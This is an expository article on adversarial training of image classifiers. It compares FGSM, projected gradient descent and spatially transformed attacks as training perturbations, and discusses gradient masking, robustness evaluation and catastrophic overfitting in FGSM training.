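# FGSM, projected gradient descent and spatially transformed attacks as training perturbations: a comparison

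## How adversarial training works and what the choice of attack decides

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, harder to fool. During training, an attack alters each image to push the model towards a mistake, and the model learns from the altered image with its correct label. Gonçalves et al. (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, describe it as the most widely used strategy for making networks robust. Researchers have trained networks on several attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all the pixel values in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) changes them in many smaller steps. Spatially transformed attacks move pixels instead of changing their values. What a network learns to resist depends on which attack is used in training.

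### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and returns the most probable label. Its parameters, often millions of numbers written together as θ, determine the scores.

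The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, a list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input image. This gradient has one slope for each pixel value, and a positive slope means that brightening that pixel raises the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the training gradient, also computes this one efficiently.

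Three datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. ImageNet is much larger and harder, and its usual version has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such inputs for every network they studied. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

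Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, account for that gap with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If the weights have average size m and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still moves by only ε. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, and on average these changes cancel, so a useful training attack has to look for the harmful direction. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST images with a random ±ε added to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of images altered by FGSM, against 89.4% for a network without that training.

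### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimisation inside that one. It gives each image a worst-case loss W, the highest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

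Training then looks for the parameters that make W small on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Here (x, y) is an image and its label drawn from the data distribution D, δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst-case loss. The idea is older than this paper. Bai, Luo and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Huang and colleagues with the first such min-max problem for training networks, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*.

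In practice the two optimisations alternate. The training program takes a small batch of images, runs the attack on them against the current network, computes the loss on the altered images, and updates the parameters with the gradient of that loss. It then attacks the next batch using the updated network. The min-max formula includes only the loss on altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on unaltered and altered images.

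This procedure treats the altered image as fixed while it updates the parameters, although the attack would alter the image differently for a different network. Mądry and colleagues justify the shortcut with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a continuously differentiable function, the gradient at a solution of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because some of their units have kinks and the attack finds only approximate maximisers. The evidence that the shortcut works is therefore experimental. The loss on altered images fell consistently during Mądry and colleagues' training runs.

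For a deep network, the inner problem is usually intractable to solve exactly because the loss has many separate peaks inside S. The choice of approximate maximiser therefore matters, because the network trains on the best change the attack finds.

### The set of allowed changes and the algorithm that searches it

Choosing an attack for adversarial training involves two separate choices. The first is the set S of altered versions of an image that the network should classify correctly. The second is the algorithm that searches S for a damaging version.

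In most of this research S is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest entry:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

A limit of ε on this norm lets an attack change every pixel value at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. (The ℓ2 norm, also used in the literature, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change.) The number ε is the attack's budget. Usual budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 3% of the range, and some papers write it as 8, on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary digital images. The MNIST budget is much larger, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues, who used 0.25, point out that people can still read them easily after changes of that size.

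With the same perturbation budget, FGSM and PGD can search the same ball, so training on either has the same formal objective. They differ in how thoroughly they search the ball before each parameter update. A more thorough search takes more computing time, because each gradient step of an attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Training on seven-step PGD therefore takes about eight forward-backward passes per update, including the one for the parameters, while FGSM takes two. The number of steps is only a rough guide to an attack's strength, though. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations and depends heavily on the step size.

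A spatial attack changes the set of allowed perturbations, so that the altered image is a warped copy of x. stAdv, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2018, optimises a smooth flow field that gives each pixel a displacement vector. Simpler versions rotate and shift the whole image. If the attack has a budget, the budget limits distance or angle instead of changes in brightness.

These spatial changes mostly fall outside an ℓ∞ ball of the usual size. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel changes the pixels along the edge of each stroke from near 0 to near 1. The ℓ∞ distance is close to 1, more than three times the MNIST budget, though a person sees the same digit in almost the same place. The ℓ∞ ball also contains changes that a spatial attack can't make. In a patch of even grey, moving pixels around changes nothing, while a pixel attack can brighten or darken each of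 them separately.

This distinction separates two reasons a trained network can fail. If a network trained on FGSM fails against PGD at the same budget, the damaging images were in S, and a better search could have found them. If a network trained on PGD fails against a rotation, the search may have been good, but the rotated image was outside S, so more PGD steps would not have added it to the training data.

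Mądry and colleagues state that the formula's guarantee covers only the changes in S. If the loss is small for all of them, no permitted attack can fool the network. They used the ℓ∞ ball and left broader notions of visual similarity to future research. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, likewise caution that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other distance measures. There is still a reasonable case for starting with such balls. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that these balls match real threats poorly, but value them for being precise enough to test. They argue that a network that fails even within these balls will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

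### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Every comparison should include it because a robust network that does badly on ordinary images may be useless, particularly where attacks are rare. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack, and it is meaningless unless the attack and its budget are stated.

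Most tests use white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, including the network's parameters and how the defence works. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may, for instance, only be able to submit images and read the results. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with an old principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

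An attack can fail on an image because no harmful change exists within the budget or because the attack did not find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 0.7. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label, but FGSM did not find this change.

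Testing with the attack used in training makes the problem worse. Training can lower the loss on the images that attack produces either by making the network correct throughout S, which is the aim, or by changing the loss around the training images so that the network's gradients no longer lead the attack to the remaining errors. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, and it makes the network look more robust than it is. Rerunning the training attack doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on that attack even when it is the strongest known, because training a network against one attack has probably changed which attack is strongest.

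Gradient masking can arise from rounding. If a network's logits are very large, the correct label gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved PGD following the cross-entropy gradient lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, but a set of more varied attacks at the same budget lowered it to 40.22%, close to the 43.17% that Atzmon and colleagues had reported themselves. Dividing all the logits by a constant changes none of the network's decisions, but it made ordinary PGD much more effective.

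Masking was common among published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from a single 2018 conference and found that seven depended on it; they broke six of those completely and one in part. They also listed five warning signs: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger budget does not make attacks succeed more often, and an unlimited budget does not bring success to 100%. Any of these is a reason to suspect masking, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that treating the five signs as a sufficient test had become a trend, although they do not capture every case of masking.

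AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, is now a standard answer to the problem for pixel attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each new network:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and follows the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
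- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They propose the set as a minimum test, and a better attack could still lower the measured accuracy.

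All four attacks in AutoAttack change pixel values within a norm limit. A high score on it is good evidence that a network resists changes within that limit, however they were found, but it is no evidence that the network resists rotation or warping. Testing that resistance requires spatial attacks, and Carlini and colleagues recommend including rotations and translations in the tests of any image defence that claims to be general.

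## Networks trained on FGSM and on PGD compared

Since FGSM and PGD search the same ℓ∞ ball, differences between the networks trained on them come from how each method searches it. FGSM computes a single gradient at the original image, while PGD computes a new one after every step.

### The FGSM step

FGSM rests on a linear approximation of the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small change δ,

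$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attack has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. This limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attack can maximise each term on its own. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full permitted size, which gives the FGSM formula:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

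The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A pixel with a small slope moves as far as one with a large slope, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. An ℓ2 limit would apply to all the pixels together, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient g.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the FGSM step is the most damaging change in the ball, so training on FGSM images solves the inner maximisation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

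A deep network's loss is not linear in its input, so the FGSM step only approximates the most damaging perturbation. The first FGSM training experiments still looked successful. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST with FGSM, and its error rate on FGSM images was 17.9%, down from 89.4% without adversarial training. Its error on unaltered digits also fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. They tested it only on FGSM images, some of them computed on another network, so the experiment did not show whether a more thorough search would find errors that FGSM missed.

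There is also direct evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their output is made of flat pieces joined at creases. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that there are more creases in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The attack can still work because it only requires the loss to be higher at the end of the step.

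### The PGD search

PGD runs as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step size, α, in the direction of the sign of its slope.
4. Cut any total change larger than ε back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

One round, from the change δ at step t to the change at step t + 1, is

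$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y))\big)$$

where "clip" means that each entry outside the range goes to the nearer end of it. Implementations also keep every pixel value within the range of a valid image.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Seven steps can move a pixel value by up to 14, so the search can cross most of the 16-wide allowed range from any starting point. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. They ran PGD only once per image in each training batch, because the image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

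The two attacks can give different results even on a single pixel. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ, with δ between −8 and 8, changes the loss by δ − δ²/8. The slope is 1 − δ/4, which equals 1 at the original image, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8. The linear approximation predicts a gain of 8, but the actual gain is 8 − 64/8 = 0, because the step overshoots the maximum at δ = 4.

PGD starting from zero with a step size of 2 moves first to δ = 2, where the gain is 1.5 and the slope is still positive. The next step takes it to δ = 4, where the gain peaks at 2 and the slope is zero, so it stops there. If FGSM supplied the training image, the network would train on an input no harder than the original, and the harmful change δ = 4 would never enter the training data.

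A random start seldom leads exactly to the peak. From δ = −3, the same attack moves to −1, 1, 3 and 5, then alternates between 3 and 5 because the slope changes sign between them. Both points give a gain of 1.875, which is close to the best. Smaller steps would end nearer the peak but require computing more gradients.

The budget also matters. If the limit in this example were 2 instead of 8, FGSM would jump to δ = 2, which is the best point in the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues observed that in real networks, too, at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar images, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

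At larger budgets, FGSM and PGD perturbations look quite different. FGSM changes every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, unless that would take it outside the valid range. At ε = 8, almost all of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image end up 8 higher or 8 lower. PGD can change a pixel value by any amount up to ε. Mądry and colleagues found PGD perturbations that, overall, pointed against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM cannot produce.

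Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was only 0.13, even though the network had no adversarial training.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of residual network, a common image classifier design, on CIFAR-10. The wide version had layers ten times as wide as the simple one. They trained each size on unaltered images, on FGSM images and on seven-step PGD images, then attacked all six networks on the 10,000 test images with a budget of 8. The percentages below are accuracies. "Random + FGSM" makes a small random change before the FGSM step.

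| Network | Training images | Unaltered | FGSM | Random + FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

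Under FGSM, the FGSM-trained wide network reached 95.1% accuracy and the PGD-trained one 56.1%, so a test with FGSM alone would rank the FGSM-trained network far higher. Under PGD, the order reverses. The FGSM-trained networks got every PGD image wrong, which is slightly worse than the networks with no adversarial training. The PGD-trained networks kept much of their accuracy under both attacks.

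The FGSM-trained network also did worse when the attacker had no access to it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a wide network trained on unaltered images and tested the other networks on the resulting images. The FGSM-trained wide network classified 56.5% of them correctly, compared with 86.0% for the PGD-trained one.

Testing with PGD might favour a network trained on PGD. As a partial check, Mądry and colleagues ran a 30-step attack with a different loss function, from Carlini and Wagner. The PGD-trained wide network scored 46.8% on it, close to its 45.8% under PGD-20. The comparison between FGSM and PGD training covers a single perturbation budget and does not report how much results vary between training runs, but a gap of more than 40 points is unlikely to be chance.

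Larger PGD-trained networks were more accurate, though mostly on unaltered images. Going from the simple to the wide network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.1. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a very small network and kept doubling its size. After PGD training, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary, because it has to put a whole box of altered images on the correct side instead of a single point.

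### How far PGD can be trusted as a search

PGD training helps only if PGD comes close to the worst change in the ball. To check whether it does, Mądry and colleagues took individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme values, but the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball. The loss therefore has many separate peaks of similar height, and one run of PGD reaches about as high a loss as any other.

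From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The restarts support the narrower claim that the starting point matters little, and support it well. They can't rule out a high, isolated peak that PGD never reaches, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. Restarts did matter somewhat on MNIST, where the accuracy of the PGD-trained network fell from 91.8% with one run of 100 steps to 89.3% with 20 runs. Similar losses across restarts are also weak evidence if the gradients are faulty, as in the network whose very large logits caused the gradient to round to zero.

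### Label leaking

The FGSM-trained networks in the table did better on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, which should not happen if FGSM makes images harder to classify. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already found this effect on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) and named it label leaking. Their FGSM-trained Inception v3 classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly and 88.7% of images altered by FGSM with a budget of 8.

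Their explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the pattern of changes carries information about the label that the network learns to use. In support of this, the effect disappeared when they used multi-step attacks, whose changes are more varied. It also disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that moves the image towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability, so the attack never uses the correct label. That network scored 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on altered ones.

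*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes that leaking requires the correct label, reporting that it occurred even when the attack had no access to true labels. The paper attributes the leaking to the shape of the loss. After one-step training, the gradients at the original and altered images could point in slightly opposite directions, so that a step along the original gradient lowered the loss. This is a more extreme version of the overshoot in the one-pixel example. If the loss in that example changed by δ − δ²/7, the FGSM image would have a loss about 1.1 lower than the original, while changing the pixel by 3.5 would still raise the loss by 1.75. Both mechanisms may operate at once, and in either case a high score on FGSM images is weak evidence of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues recommend against testing with FGSM computed from the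 correct label.

Switching to the least-likely-label attack stopped the leaking but did not make the network robust to multi-step attacks. Against a multi-step version of FGSM with a budget of 8, the network trained on the least-likely-label attack scored 23.5%, compared with 26.4% for an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks and saw no benefit, which contradicts the later CIFAR-10 results. They suspected that ImageNet needed much larger networks.

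### Taking the attack out of the network's control

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the failure of one-step training to gradient masking. The network can learn a loss that curves sharply near each image, which makes the single step a poor attack. This satisfies the training objective just as well as real robustness would. They found clear signs of masking in the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations had fallen from 0.13 to 0.02. With a budget of 16, the one-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%, but adding a random step first raised it to 64.8%.

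That random step had almost no effect on the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the table, so it does not reliably detect masking. Training with it does not reliably prevent masking either. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the attack with the random step, the network's accuracy was more than 90% under that attack but 18.0% under PGD-20.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It computes some of the training perturbations on other, already trained networks. A network cannot resist these perturbations by changing its own loss surface, because the attack never uses its gradients. They tested the method on ImageNet with attacks computed on further networks not used in training. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the worst error rate under these black-box attacks was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with one-step training and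 27.0% with ensemble training. Ensemble training raised the error on unaltered images only from 19.6% to 20.2%. The ensemble-trained network placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences.

The gain is limited to attacks made without access to the network's gradients. When the attacker could use those gradients, multi-step attacks succeeded about as often as they had after ordinary one-step training. PGD training addresses this stronger attacker by improving the search for adversarial perturbations, but it requires more computation.

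### The price of PGD training

Training on seven-step PGD takes about four times as much computation as training on FGSM, so researchers keep trying to repair one-step training despite catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. The repaired methods come close to multi-step training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the only method that beats the paper's own one-step method on CIFAR-10 is a multi-step one that takes several times as much computation.

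PGD training also lowers clean accuracy. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one. FGSM training lowered the wide network's accuracy by 4.9 points and gave it no resistance to PGD. The drop in clean accuracy has since shrunk but persists. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, and on CIFAR-10 no robust model matches its ordinary counterpart. Where the architectures correspond directly, the gaps range from 4.8 to 7.8 points.

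Training for too long can also make these networks less robust on new images, whereas ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images or at least do not get much worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the network during training. Its accuracy on test images under PGD-10 reached 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update. By the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%, even though the loss on altered training images was still falling.

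Rice and colleagues call this gradual decline robust overfitting, which is distinct from catastrophic overfitting. They found it on four datasets and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. It was most severe on ImageNet, where further training of publicly released models cut accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5% at a budget of 4/255. It also occurs in one-step training.

Stopping training early was the best remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of a smaller network that did best on them under attack. It scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version from any point in training. Penalizing large weights, masking out patches of the training images and blending pairs of images all did worse when training ran to the end. Wider networks reached higher peak scores, but their scores also declined as training continued.

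Plain PGD training, stopped early at its best point, reached 57.7% accuracy under PGD-20. TRADES, a well-known alternative that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% with the same architecture and test. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping could account for nearly all the gains over PGD training reported up to 2020.

### The best results now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack or any stronger attack known to break them. In April 2026 the top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers its accuracy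 to 73.10%.

Mądry and colleagues' wide network scored 45.8% in 2017, so the record has risen by about 28 points. The true gain is probably a little larger, because AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD-20. Much of the rise came with more training data and larger networks:

| Model | Extra training data | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network, PGD-10 training | None | 46.95% |
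| Carmon et al., 2019 | Unlabelled images | 59.53% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |

The baseline comes from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the 2019 figure from RobustBench, and the 2023 figure from an older copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website. The numbers in the network names are the depth and the width.

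These models differ in training method, data and size, so the table can't show exactly how much each contributed, but more controlled comparisons help. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the training data of their small network, and its best accuracy under PGD rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Mądry and colleagues gained only 2.1 points by making their network ten times wider. In Rice and colleagues' replication, early stopping added 8.2 points without new data or a larger network. These results suggest that data and size together account for most of the 28 points, with data probably contributing more, and that better training practice accounts for much of the rest.

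Scaling up further will probably not bring robust accuracy to 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* fits curves to robust accuracy as networks, datasets and computing budgets grow, and the curves level off below 100%. People also misclassified many of the altered images that the record network got wrong. In those cases the attack stayed within the usual limit of 8/255 but changed the image so much that the original label no longer fit.

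## Why robustness from FGSM training can vanish within one epoch

Many networks that finish FGSM training with no resistance to PGD had some earlier. The resistance builds up over several epochs (passes through the training images) and then disappears, often within a single epoch. This loss is called catastrophic overfitting, and it probably explains why Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks scored 0.0% under PGD.

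### The discovery

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) identified and named the effect in *Fast is better than free*. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. When they stopped training just before the drop in robustness, clean accuracy was 71.14% and PGD accuracy was 38.86%. By the end of the full run, clean accuracy had risen to 85.18% and PGD accuracy had fallen to 0.00%.

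Here, "overfitting" means fitting the attack too closely, whereas the word usually means doing well on training images and badly on new ones. PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that FGSM accuracy jumps on both training and test images at the moment of collapse. The paper also reports the collapse when training on a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary, so the FGSM formula itself is not the cause.

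The discovery also explained some erratic earlier results. Wong and colleagues repeated Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST training, which takes a random step before FGSM. Over ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 percentage points, so some runs must have stayed fairly robust while others lost nearly all robustness.

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM images were too uniform. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, so the network trains only on the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, which is a box, and never on its interior. In support of this, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the box, whereas those against one that had not collapsed tended to lie near the edge.

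Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by pushing each pixel change out to the full +ε or −ε after ten PGD steps, so that the PGD-trained network was also trained only on corners. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% for FGSM training. Training only on corners therefore does not destroy robustness if the attack picks damaging ones. The harmful changes inside the box are still a useful clue, because FGSM's single step skips over them.

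### The collapse in slow motion

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a run in which accuracy on held-out images under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network still resisted FGSM. To see what happened inside that epoch, Chao Pan, who wrote the paper, retrained a ResNet-18 (a residual network with 18 layers) with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every 100 batches he saved the current weights, w, and a moving average of them, w̄, which training updates after each batch:

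$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

Each new batch contributes so little that the average reflects roughly the last couple of thousand batches, and a sudden change in w barely affects it at first.

In three runs, robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Within 100 batches, the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The PGD-10 accuracy of the averaged weights stayed at 44–46% throughout. By saving the weights every 25 batches, Pan found that the drop took about 75 batches.

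The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy began to fall, so the training attack was getting worse before the network lost its robustness. About 16% of the images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median one, and these were mostly images that the network had classified correctly by a small margin. Images failed in a similar order in an independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

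Pan then asked what the training loss looks like between the averaged and the current weights. He moved along a straight line from one to the other,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. He did this for 12 pairs of saved weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line, but on the six later lines PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value, with most of the fall coming after α passed about 0.6. No barrier of high loss separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones. Once the weights have moved, the loss gives training almost no reason to bring them back.

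### How the training attack stops working

FGSM training evaluates the loss at one altered version of each image. To see why that is risky, consider the straight line from the image to its FGSM version. Let t be the distance that each pixel value has moved, and let S be the sum of the absolute slopes at the original image. If the slope falls steadily along the line at a rate c, the loss has risen by

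$$G(t) = S\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,t^2$$

This gain peaks at t = S/c, but FGSM always goes to t = ε. If c is below S/ε, the loss is still rising when the attack stops. Above that value, the attack overshoots the peak, as in the earlier one-pixel example. When c reaches 2S/ε, the loss on the FGSM image is no higher than on the original, although a change half as large would still raise the loss by Sε/4.

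Training can produce this curvature in the following way:

1. At the start, the loss is close to linear around each image, so FGSM finds nearly the worst change and the network gains real robustness.
2. Each update lowers the loss at the FGSM point. As Tramèr and colleagues pointed out, bending the loss near the image achieves this as well as real robustness does.
3. Where the loss bends, FGSM overshoots the peak, which never enters the training data, so nothing flattens it.
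4. The training images are now barely harder than unaltered ones. The network learns to classify ordinary images better, and its clean accuracy rises.

Multi-step PGD interrupts this process because it can stop at a peak inside the box. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) found signs of the same process on MNIST. During one-step training, its measure of the attack's strength rose, then fell rapidly until the attack no longer generated harmful perturbations.

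### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending by comparing the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the box around it. Their gradient alignment is

$$A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\eta\sim U([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is random noise, with each of its d entries drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. An alignment of 1 means the gradient points the same way everywhere in the box, so its signs are also the same everywhere and the FGSM step increases the loss as much as any change in the box can. An alignment near 0 means the gradient at the image is almost no guide to the gradient elsewhere in the box.

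In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255, alignment started at 0.85. Until the collapse around epoch 23, the average loss on PGD images was never more than 1.05 times the loss on FGSM images, so FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD. Alignment then fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. PGD accuracy on test images dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

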